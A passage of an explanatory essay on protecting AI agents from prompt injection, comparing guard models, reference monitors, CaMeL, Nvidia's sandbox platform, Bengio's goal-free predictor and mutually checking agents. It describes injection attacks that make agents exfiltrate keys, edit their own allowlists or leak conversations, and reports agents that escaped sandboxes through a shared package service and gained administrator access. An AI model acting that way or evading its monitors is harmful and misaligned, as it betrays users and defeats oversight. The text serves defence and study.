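If the guard and the agent run on similar models, the guard needs some other advantage, and part of it comes from answering a narrower question. In auto mode, the reviewing model first answers only yes or no on whether to block an action, and it reasons at length only if the answer is yes. This uses little enough compute that the guard can check actions one by one.

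A guard can also do its job without reading the attacker's text. Anthropic gives the reviewing model only the user's messages and the agent's requests to use tools. It removes the tools' outputs and the agent's own messages, so a hijacked agent can't use those messages to persuade the reviewing model.

In the invoice example, such a guard would see the company's request to pay the supplier, then the agent's requests to open the invoice, replace the bank account and prepare a payment of $48,000. It would not see the hidden line, or a second line claiming that the treasurer had confirmed the new account. The guard would have good reason to hold the payment, since nobody at the company had asked for a new account.

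This protection can also hold up honest payments. If the supplier really has moved banks and says so on the invoice, the guard receives the same sequence of requests and holds the payment. The attacker can still reach the guard through the finance agent, for example by having it write "confirmed by treasurer" in the payment's reference field. The company could prevent this by passing on only the supplier's identity, the account number and the amount, but then the guard would have even less context to judge by.

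With a guard in place, the attack has to get past both systems. If *p* is the chance that an invoice hijacks the finance agent, and *q* is the chance that the guard approves the payment once that has happened, the chance of a loss is

p × q

If a malicious invoice fools the agent 20 percent of the time, and the guard misses 10 percent of the invoices that do, then 2 percent get past both. The guard's failure rate has to be measured on invoices that have already fooled the agent, where it may be much higher than on bad invoices in general. Withholding the invoice text from the guard removes one reason for the two to fail together.

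A person can be the second check instead. Buterin proposes that risky actions should need approval from both a human and a language model, though he would skip the human for small sums, up to about $100 a day. He hopes the two will fail in different ways, and Anthropic's test offers a rough check on that. The testers had blocked 15 percent of the dangerous commands that auto mode caught, but only 6 of the 116 it let through, or 5 percent. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 percent with auto mode alone to 89.6 percent. These testers were approving requests all through a session, though, and a treasurer who gets two a week might do much better.

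### Willison's objection

The software developer Simon Willison rejected this approach early on. In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, Willison (2022) argued that in security "a solution that works 99% of the time is no good", because attackers who keep trying will find the remaining 1 percent. He quoted an attack by Marco Bueno that gave the model a new instruction and then told any injection detector to report that no injection had taken place.

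Willison pointed out that engineers have a fix known to work for attacks on databases, and when a mistake lets an attack through, they know what to correct. When an attack gets past a language model, developers can add another model, but they can't know whether that closes the hole. He allowed that 95 percent protection might be good enough for some applications, and that a person might have to approve especially dangerous actions.

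The arithmetic supports him if nothing limits the number of attempts. If each invoice has an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who sends 69 has an even chance that at least one succeeds, and an agent can write 69 invoices quickly. A real attacker would do better by learning from each failure.

Supporters of guard models can reply that an imperfect filter still makes attacks harder. Suppose the guard's first refusal prompts a call to the supplier, who discovers the break-in and changes the mailbox password. The attacker then gets one attempt at a 1 percent chance of success instead of 69. But if he can buy the same guard and practise on his own computer, his failures do him little harm, and the company sees only the attack that works. A filter's value therefore depends on both its success rate and whether attackers can practise unseen.

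Others think the filters have changed. Alan Zabihi, whose company Superagent sells protection for agents, grants that Willison was mostly right in 2022. Filters then were either simple classifiers that blocked too much or general models such as GPT-3, which fell for the same tricks as the model they protected. But Zabihi (2025) argues that developers can now use AI to defend their agents meaningfully. Anthropic went further in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans. It reported that Trajectory Labs, an outside firm it had commissioned, made 720 attempts using 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and that none succeeded against three of Anthropic's latest models.

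That is a strong result, but it can't settle an argument about the last 1 percent. When a test finds no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Repeated attempts at one scenario are not independent, so it is safer to use 72 for *n*, which gives an upper limit of about 4 percent. A fixed set of scenarios also can't show how well the guard would handle an attacker who adapts to it.

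Willison has partly changed his mind. In his comment on the change, also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He still doubted its protection against deliberate attacks and wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80 percent of the time. The attack hid harmful code among downloaded files so that an ordinary-looking command would run it. In a few runs the agent noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the agent from doing so.

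Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, at first treated this as a prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it wasn't one, because the model had never followed the attacker's instructions. Either way, a reviewer that judges commands by how they look can miss harm in the files those commands load, and withholding the files' contents from the reviewer makes the harm harder to catch. Willison agreed with Rehberger that, where a deliberate attack is possible, agents are safe only in a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords that the agents can access.

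## The case for guards that are not agents

The sandbox that Willison and Rehberger recommend contains no model for an attacker to persuade. It is a fixed limit, a restriction that ordinary software or hardware enforces from outside the model, with the same result every time. Hurwicz's tyre-slashing car park worked the same way. A fixed limit ends the regress because it contradicts line 4, the claim that only another guard agent can guard a guard agent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed ending it instead with a guard that would keep the intelligence of a model but have no goals, and would only estimate how likely an action is to cause harm.

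### The model as an untrusted part

Operating systems routinely run programs that may be faulty or hostile. They stay secure by checking each program's requests, which doesn't require knowing what the program is meant to do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that engineers treat the model inside an agent the same way. A component called a reference monitor sits between the model and everything the model could affect, and permits or rejects each requested action according to a written policy. If the policy forbids the finance agent to edit supplier records, the monitor blocks the edit, whatever prompted it.

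*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) advises against giving the monitor's job to a guard agent. Nobody can state exactly which actions a model will permit in which circumstances, so nobody can prove that it enforces a policy. The paper contrasts such a guard with a processor's no-execute bit, which is useful because it always stops the processor from running the contents of marked areas of memory as a program. A guard model sometimes fails, and attackers can use automated methods to find harmless-looking text that gets past it.

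The paper takes five principles from older work on computer security. One is least privilege, which would have denied the finance agent its editing rights. Tamper resistance means that an agent can't alter the machinery that restrains it, including the policy. Complete mediation means that the monitor checks every request. Secure information flow governs where information may go once an agent has it. For example, an agent may need a password to do its job but have no reason to send it to a stranger's server. The fifth principle is that people are a weak link. They approve requests they don't understand and write overly permissive policies, and a good design accounts for this.

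### Eleven attacks

To support its argument, the paper examines eleven attacks on commercial agents. In one, an attacker hid an instruction in a code file for Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out using ping, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. Claude Code asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its makers had exempted ping. A computer has to look up a named address before it can ping it, and the lookup carried the keys to a server the attacker controlled.

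Amp, a programming agent from the company Sourcegraph, kept its list of pre-approved commands in a settings file that the agent could edit. An injected instruction made Amp add the attacker's commands to the list. In a third case, a malicious document or website planted an instruction in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac application. From then on, the application sent the attacker the user's conversations, hidden in the web address of an invisible image.

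The paper classes all eleven attacks as failures of information flow, and at least six also as failures of least privilege. Ten of the eleven are demonstrations by Rehberger, one of the paper's authors, and they show what a skilled attacker can do but not how often real attackers do it. It's also easier to name the broken principle afterwards than to write the right rule in advance. Amp's case has a simple remedy, which is to stop the agent from editing its own settings, but other cases don't. In one, an attacker led ChatGPT's browsing agent, Operator, from a page on the code-sharing site GitHub to a settings page on another site. Operator then copied the user's personal details from there into the attacker's page. The paper rejects asking the user to confirm every step, because users lack the patience and often the expertise. It prefers a sandbox or controls on information flow, but says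 that building these for a model remains an open problem.

### Keeping the plan apart from the data

CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") is the best-known attempt at such controls. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools. It never receives text from outside, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

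Willison describes a gap in his design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and a line planted by an attacker can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model's plan then runs as written and sends the document to the attacker.

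CaMeL closes the gap by recording where each value came from:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs a fact from outside text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which must return a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
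4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy, and then runs the tool, refuses, or asks the user.

If the company asks its finance agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice, the privileged model might write this program:

```
invoice = get_latest_invoice(supplier)
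amount  = ask_quarantined_model("total due", invoice, type=Money)
account = get_account_on_file(supplier)
prepare_payment(account, amount)
```

No line of the program edits the supplier's record. The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can return nothing except a sum of money, so the request to replace the bank account has no effect. The attacker might still get the quarantined model to return $480,000 instead of $48,000. But the tag on that value shows it came from the invoice, and a policy could require any amount from an invoice to match the purchase order.

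The result depends on the plan, though. Invoices usually include an account number, and the privileged model might have written a program that takes the number from the invoice. The hidden line could then supply the attacker's account number without adding any step to the program. Only a policy would stop the payment, such as one that allows transfers only to account numbers from the company's own records. Somebody at the company would need to have written that policy already.

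CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is honest. If the clerk asks the agent to pay his shell company, the privileged model will write a program that pays it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) adds that an attacker may trick an honest user into submitting a harmful request, as in phishing. The paper also notes that CaMeL doesn't inspect what the agent tells people. A summary of a document can repeat a planted instruction to forward a file, and the reader may obey it. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, propose extra screening for both problems, which would partly bring back the kind of filter CaMeL was meant to make unnecessary.

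### What the separation costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues first reported that an agent using CaMeL completed 67 percent of the tasks. Their revised paper gives 77 percent, compared with 84 percent for the same kind of agent without protection. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) therefore describes the two agents as performing comparably.

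In some later tests, CaMeL reduced task completion much more. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, while the rival completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their setup, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents working together on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, excluding 29 tasks that nobody could complete as specified. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

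Most of these failures happened because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data, and sometimes only the data show that the task needs another step. An ordinary agent would add the step, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program. It therefore does better if the privileged model anticipates more of what might happen, which may explain why stronger models lost less. The privileged model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add that information to the tool descriptions.

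CaMeL's security depends heavily on whether its policies are switched on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports runs with and without them. Without policies, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. With policies, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Two other attacks also succeeded without policies. In these, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program with a loop that could call any tool the file named. The attacker could then use the file to choose what the program did, without changing the program itself.

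Other fixed limits may block less useful work. *Environment Steering* (2026) tested ten defences, including CaMeL, on the AgentDyn benchmark with the model Qwen3 235B. CaMeL and five others stopped most attacks but completed few tasks, while three others completed many tasks but let many attacks through. The paper's own method, which controls where data may flow, completed 61 percent of the tasks with no successful attack. When it blocks an action, it tells the agent which rule the action broke, so the agent can look for a permitted way to do the job. This raised the share of tasks completed by 6.5 percentage points, and a message that didn't name the rule brought no such gain. These results come from the method's inventors and a single model. Naming the broken rule would also help a misaligned agent search for a gap in the rules.

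Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking are also harder to protect. An attacker can imitate a cookie banner so that the agent clicks the wrong button, without changing the agent's plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) therefore added two models to check what the agent sees. These models had trouble telling false banners from real ones, and they rejected more legitimate pages as the researchers made them stricter. They also left a defence designed to avoid trusting models dependent on two of them to interpret the screen. The extra checks raised the token overhead, a measure of how much text the models process, from 1.88 times to 6.57 times.

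### When protected agents pass messages

CaMeL protects one agent, but companies often divide work among several. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether the protection still works when agents share a task. They built a system in which an orchestrator agent could call on a database agent and a notification agent, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to summarize all job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

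The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their programs. But the orchestrator's program put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its privileged model treated the whole message as a trusted request and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and emailed it to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent handled as untrusted data reached the next agent as an instruction.

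They also prove that this problem extends to other systems in which agents call other agents as tools, assuming that users can ask an agent to use one tool and pass the result to another. If such a system has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence an agent's plan, even if every agent is secure by itself. A guard agent is exposed in the same way if the finance agent's message to it quotes the invoice.

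One remedy is to give agents separate channels for instructions and for data. The orchestrator may write "send the recipient the provided content", but the content travels as a labelled value that the next agent's privileged model never reads. The interpreter enforces this by rejecting any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests with 949 attacks on each of five models, the average success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the separate channels.

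The averages hide a large difference between models. Of the attacks, 36.1 percent succeeded against unprotected GPT-4.1 and none against unprotected GPT-5.5, so the test couldn't show whether protection makes GPT-5.5 safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune, because their attacks didn't adapt to the target and participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested. Their interpreter also inherits a weakness from CaMeL's. It can leave a value marked as trusted when an untrusted condition has influenced it, so software of this kind can be wrong even though it gives the same answer every time.

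### Nvidia's platform

CaMeL is a research design, but in September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia released a commercial system based on similar principles, the Open Agent Safety Platform. The release came after several AI companies reported that agents had escaped their test environments. NVIDIA (2026) compares the platform with the web browser, which made the internet safer by isolating each page instead of trusting websites.

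The platform's software, OpenShell, runs each agent in its own sandbox. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*, the only route from the sandbox to the network goes through a program called the supervisor, which checks requests against the company's policy. The agent can use outside services without seeing the passwords for them. It can also ask for more access. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* reports that in an integration Salesforce built, a person approves or rejects these requests in Slack. NVIDIA says that OpenShell denies access by default and that nothing the model writes can influence how OpenShell enforces the policy.

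OpenShell also includes a prover, which uses formal logic to verify what permissions a policy grants. It could show that two harmless-looking rules together let the finance agent edit supplier records, but the company would still have to decide whether to forbid that.

The second part, Sentry, runs on a separate processor, the BlueField-4, that the agent can't reach. In one of Nvidia's server designs, this processor sits between the agent and its model, where it can record what the agent sends and receives. It can also stop the agent by cutting the connection, because the agent can't choose its next action without its model. The company's treasurer needed a record like this, which a hijacked agent can't rewrite.

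Much of this relies on Nvidia's own claims. The company says that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds, but HotHardware notes that it has given few details. The figure also excludes the time Sentry takes to detect a problem. A simple rule can immediately catch an agent's request for a forbidden address. But Sentry is also supposed to inspect agents' reasoning, and judging whether that reasoning is dangerous requires interpreting text. Separate hardware protects the system that interprets the text from tampering, but doesn't make its judgements correct. Sentry also requires supported hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), while OpenShell is free and runs on other makers' processors.

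In *What OpenShell gets right, what NemoClaw still can't fix*, Trend Micro praises OpenShell's isolation but objects that OpenShell doesn't inspect what agents say to one another. A hijacked agent could therefore corrupt every agent that relies on its output. Trend Micro sells security products, but its objection fits what Peters-Gill and colleagues found. In their experiment, the notification agent had permission to send email, so a sandbox that checked only permissions would have let the applicants' data out.

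### Whether a capable agent can escape

Some critics doubt that fixed limits can hold a sufficiently capable agent, and the break-in at Hugging Face is evidence for their view. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts that OpenAI had placed its agents in separate sandboxes and restricted their network access, but the agents shared a service for fetching software packages. They used it to pass messages between sandboxes and to make internet requests. They then broke into Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

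The paper replies that these limits broke its principles. The package service let requests through unchecked, so mediation was incomplete, and the agents could pass information to each other through a shared space they could write to. This is a fair diagnosis, but it makes the position hard to refute, since any escape would show that some path had gone unchecked. In practice, the approach depends on engineers finding all such paths before a capable agent does. OpenAI's trusted base included a package service that was too permissive for the sandboxes to be secure. Finding every such component is hard in a large company's network but much easier in a payment system that can do only four things.

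Fixed limits have an advantage when engineers repair them. If an engineer narrows the set of permitted actions and changes nothing else, everything that was forbidden before stays forbidden. Retraining a guard model doesn't guarantee this, because a model that has learned to catch one trick may start to miss another.

### Who writes the rules

A reference monitor needs a policy, and the right policy for an agent changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to comment that issue 745 is done in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, but blocks everything else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy should change, and by then the agent has read text that strangers may have written.

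Nobody will write such policies by hand for every request. A model could translate each request into a policy, but then its mistakes would become part of the rules, and the trusted base would again contain a model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that the formal policy should match the plain-language request on every action in every situation. It adds that no procedure can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous, and leaves the problem open for other researchers.

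Permanent rules are easier, but they accumulate. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. They suggest sorting actions by risk, so that an agent could read a calendar after a basic check, move a file to a shared folder after a quick confirmation, and send money only after a full check and approval by more than one method. Willison is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. He has worked on web security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service.

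### Harm within the rules

Even a well-written policy can permit a harmful action. Tallam and Miller point out that an agent with permission to send email can send confidential data in a plausible message.

CaMeL's tags narrow this gap, but they record where a value came from, not whether it is true. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL, one of the two attacks that succeeded involved a payment directed by a document, a case they had excluded from the threats CaMeL was meant to stop. *The LLMbda Calculus* observes that four independently built systems failed on much the same cases, and suggests that these failures mark a limit of the whole approach. If the company tells its agent to pay whatever account the invoice names, the agent follows that instruction even when it pays the attacker. A digital signature wouldn't help, because the attacker is writing from the supplier's real mailbox.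 The paper on systems security makes the general point that proving where a message came from doesn't prove that it is correct.

A company can respond by removing the choice, for instance by paying only accounts on file and changing those only after a phone call to the supplier. The delay seems worthwhile for payments, but such rules are less suited to more varied work, such as answering customers.

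### A predictor without goals

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants a guard that can judge meaning without being an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world but would not try to change it. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million in donations.

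Scientist AI has two main parts. One produces theories that could explain the available data. The other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities, giving more weight to the more plausible theories. As a guard, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

A language model that reads "replace the account on file" in the invoice may simply do so. Scientist AI is designed to treat what people write as something to explain, so it would compare theories of why somebody put those words there. The supplier may have changed banks, or a thief may have broken into its mailbox. White type on a white page is much more likely under the second theory, so the hidden line would count as evidence of fraud. Scientist AI could draw this conclusion without a rule about white type,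 whereas a fixed limit would need somebody to have written one in advance.

Bengio and colleagues would remove the guard's goals because an agent with goals may have a motive to deceive its overseers. A guard that only predicts would gain nothing from a false answer. But predictions can influence what they predict, so a system rewarded for accuracy might learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. They therefore propose that the system answer as if nobody would act on its answer.

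### A bound on harm

An earlier paper sets out part of the mathematics. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues imagine an ideal reasoner that considers a list of theories about the world. Each theory τ gives a probability h(τ, x) that action x causes harm. Before seeing any data, the reasoner gives each theory a weight P(τ), and after seeing data D it updates the weight to P(τ | D). The obvious estimate of the risk is the weighted average:

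P(harm | x, D) = Σ P(τ | D) h(τ, x), summed over all τ

The average can be badly wrong. Suppose the reasoner gives 95 percent weight to a theory under which a payment is safe, and 5 percent to one under which it is certain to go to a thief. The average risk is 5 percent, but if the second theory is true, the real risk is 100 percent. The paper therefore proposes looking for a theory that is both plausible and cautious.

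The easier case assumes that the data are independent observations from an unchanging source. Let τ̃ be the theory with the largest value of P(τ | D) h(τ, x), and let τ* be the true theory. Then, by definition,

P(τ̃ | D) h(τ̃, x) ≥ P(τ* | D) h(τ*, x)

With enough data, the true theory τ* has at least as much weight as any other, including the cautious theory τ̃, so P(τ* | D) ≥ P(τ̃ | D). Then h(τ̃, x) ≥ h(τ*, x), so the cautious theory never understates the real risk. The argument requires that the true theory is on the list with some weight from the start, and that data can distinguish the theories. It also doesn't establish how much data is enough.

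Attackers don't supply independent observations from an unchanging source, and the paper has a second result that drops this condition. When the data really do come from the true theory, that theory is unlikely ever to lose most of its weight. For any small number δ, the probability is at least 1 − δ that, at every point in time,

P(τ* | D) ≥ δ P(τ*)

So if the guard considers every theory whose current weight is at least δ P(τ*), and takes the highest risk that any of them gives, it will probably not understate the real risk. In simplified form:

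h(τ*, x) ≤ max h(τ, x), taken over all τ with P(τ | D) ≥ δ P(τ*)

A guard with this guarantee may block too many legitimate payments. Suppose the true theory began with a weight of one in a thousand and the company wants 99 percent confidence. The guard must then take into account every theory with a weight of at least one in 100,000. For almost any invoice, at least one of those theories will imply that the payment goes to a thief, so a guard that acts on all of them may block nearly everything. The designer also doesn't know the true theory's starting weight and has to assume a minimum. A lower minimum is safer, but it adds more theories that could lead the guard to block a payment.

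### Checking the predictor

The bound applies to an ideal reasoner that calculates every weight exactly. A real Scientist AI would be a neural network that approximates those weights, and the bound would not cover its errors. An agent that keeps proposing actions until the guard accepts one would tend to find actions whose risk the guard underestimates. Willison's arithmetic about repeated attempts applies to a predictor as much as to any other filter. Somebody also has to define harm, and many harms are harder to specify than "the money went to an account the supplier doesn't own."

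A strong predictor may also be as hard to verify as an agent. People can't yet read a large network's goals from its internal workings, so they can't confirm by inspection that a predictor has none. They can compare its estimates with what happens. If it gives 1,000 payments a 2 percent risk of fraud each, about 20 should be fraudulent. This works for common harms, but checking an estimate of one in a million would take millions of cases, which would be unacceptable if the harm were a catastrophe.

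Even if no one can read the predictor's goals, it has one advantage over an agent. It only needs to produce a number, so a company can run it without tools, accounts or network access. The restriction has to come from outside the predictor, because anyone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal and having software carry out the answers. Bengio's guard would therefore still need a fixed limit that allows its output to be used only for comparison with the threshold.

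## The case for many agents that check one another

Bengio's predictor is a single guard, and the company has to trust it. The company could instead have several guards check the same payment and each other. It would then need most of the guards to be trustworthy, but it wouldn't need to know which ones. Hurwicz's circle of three guards was a simple version of this. It left open how many honest guards are enough, a question computer scientists had already answered for one kind of group.

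### The Byzantine generals

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, wanted computer systems that keep working when a faulty component sends conflicting information to different parts of the system. They imagined generals camped around an enemy city who communicate only by messenger, some of whom may be traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and a solution must meet two conditions:

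1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

A traitor may do anything, such as telling one colleague "attack" and another "retreat". Messages are oral, so a lieutenant can also lie about what the commander told him. Under these rules, *n* generals can cope with *f* traitors only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

Three generals therefore can't cope with even one traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is lying, condition 2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. But the commander may be the traitor and have sent them different orders. Lieutenant 1 can't tell these situations apart, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who hears "retreat" from the commander has to retreat. When the commander is the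 traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats, which breaks condition 1. The paper warns against trusting informal arguments like this one and cites a rigorous proof.

Four generals can cope with one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three orders he then has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies of the order and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants report truthfully, so they end up with the same three orders and make the same decision.

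It takes at least seven generals to cope with two traitors. If six could do it, three generals could use the same method to cope with one traitor, with each playing the parts of two of the six, and that is impossible.

With seven generals, the six lieutenants again tell each other what the commander ordered. But a traitor might now give his five colleagues different reports, so those five compare what he told each of them and settle on the majority version. Each lieutenant then takes the majority of six orders, the one he received from the commander and the five he has settled on.

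If the commander is loyal and two lieutenants are traitors, a loyal lieutenant's report goes to five colleagues, of whom three are loyal. Three of the five versions are true, so a majority vote picks the true one. Each loyal lieutenant ends up with at least four true orders out of six. If the commander is a traitor, only one lieutenant is a traitor too. That lieutenant's five colleagues are all loyal, so after comparing what he told each of them, they settle on the same version of his report. All the loyal lieutenants then have the same six orders and make the same decision.

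In a later note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport credits Shostak with the method for four generals and Pease with extending it. The number of messages grows quickly with the size of the group: passing on one order takes 9 messages among four generals and 156 among seven. If seven guards each had an observation to share about a payment, they would exchange 1,092 messages.

### What the generals take for granted

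The generals' method assumes that every message arrives and that the receiver knows who sent it and notices if one is missing. If traitors could send messages in other generals' names, counting reports would be useless.

If signatures can't be forged, three generals can cope with one traitor. If the commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants exchange the signed orders, see that he is a traitor, and apply the same fallback rule. Agents can sign messages with cryptographic keys, so a well-built group of guards may be able to reach agreement with fewer than 3*f* + 1 members. But a hijacked guard can put a valid signature on a bad verdict, so if the guards vote on a payment, most of the votes still have to be sound.

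The guards can also agree and still be wrong. Lamport and colleagues point out that their method only ensures that all the processors use the same input, which may be meaningless if the device that supplied it is faulty. Seven guards could agree on what the invoice says and pay the thief. The paper's remedy is to use separate sources of input, such as several radars in a missile defence system. The company could likewise give its guards the supplier's records and the result of a phone call as well as the invoice.

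A few traitors can swing a vote when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" accepts this because neither decision could then be called bad. That is reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat. But when guard agents vote on whether to pay an invoice, paying a fraudulent one is bad however evenly the honest guards were split, and an attacker will try to write invoices that split them.

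The most important assumption is the limit on the number of traitors. Suppose an invoice has a 5 percent chance of fooling each of seven guards. If the guards fail independently, the chance that it fools three or more is about 0.4 percent. If they are copies of one model and read the same text, one hidden line in the invoice may fool all seven together, and the chance is then 5 percent, the same as with a single guard.

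### Drexler's case for variety

Eric Drexler has long argued for using different AI systems to check each other. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expects very capable AI to come from many services, each with a limited task, and objects to picturing it as one mind with goals of its own.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler argues that collusion gets harder as participants differ more in knowledge, abilities and situation, and as their roles set them against each other, as with auditors and competitors. Adding participants can also make collusion harder. He thinks designers can arrange these conditions even more easily among AI systems than among people. People could then use very capable systems to work on safety without first trusting them.

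The company could give one guard the invoice and another only the payment request and the supplier's record, so that the second guard never sees a hidden line in the invoice that might fool the first. It could train a third guard by rewarding it for finding bad payments that the others approved. A single honest guard may then be enough, provided that somebody can check its accusation, for example by phoning the supplier when the guard claims that an account doesn't belong to them.

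Acting on any guard's alarm leads to more false alarms, though. If each of ten guards wrongly flags 10 percent of honest payments, independently of the others, about 65 percent of honest payments will get at least one flag.

Drexler's conclusion that collusion "can readily be avoided" is also stronger than his premise that variety tends to make it harder. Giving agents different roles adds little variety if they had similar training. More capable systems might also find ways to coordinate that their designers didn't anticipate.

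### Rules for agents with different owners

A company can choose its own guards, but its agents will also deal with agents that belong to suppliers, customers and strangers. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for that setting. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, think AI that can do any task people routinely do may first emerge from a network of agents with complementary skills, where no agent could do everything alone. If so, making each agent safe might not be enough.

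Tomašev and colleagues would have the agents trade services in a controlled market, which *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls a sandbox economy. The paper classifies these economies partly by how freely they connect to the outside. It proposes four layers of protection: the market's rules, minimum standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside law. Tomašev and colleagues say the layers will be robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated, the same condition that seven guards have to meet.

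*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to road safety. Driver training helps, but roads also need traffic lights and speed cameras. Similar systems for agents would trace actions to particular agents and people, shape how agents interact, and detect and undo harm. An agent's identity might work like a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without displaying the driver's name. To undo harm, the company might cancel the change to the supplier's bank account before any money leaves.

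### What an owner gains by cheating

A simple calculation shows how such rules could deter fraud. Suppose an owner gains *g* by having an agent cheat, and there is a chance *q* that somebody detects the fraud and traces it to the owner. An owner who is caught keeps the gain but loses a deposit *D*, future business worth *R*, and damages *L*. On average, cheating doesn't pay if

g < q(D + R + L)

Linking agents to their owners raises *q*. Tomašev and colleagues would require every agent in the market, including those created by other agents, to have an unforgeable identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. Reputation deters cheating because the owner could lose future business. This works only if a cheat can't start again under a new name. Otherwise, *R* is at most the cost of building another reputation.

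A deposit works even if the owner has no reputation. An agent would have to put one up before taking on a high-stakes task, and would forfeit it if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. If a fraud is worth $48,000 and the overseer catches half of such frauds, the deposit would have to exceed $96,000 to deter it without other penalties. Legal liability adds damages, but only up to what the owner can pay. Insurers could charge more to cover risky agents and refuse to cover the worst.

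The overseer will sometimes punish honest agents. If it wrongly takes one bond in 200, a $96,000 bond costs an honest owner $480 per task on average, which would rule out small jobs. Safety checks also take time and computing power, so careless agents can undercut careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents could charge more, but certification can fail. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later renamed TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often checked nothing. There is evidence that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

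Like Hurwicz's incentives, these penalties influence people, not agents. If an attacker hijacks the finance agent, the penalty falls on the company. That gives the company a reason to protect its agent better, but the attacker loses nothing.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

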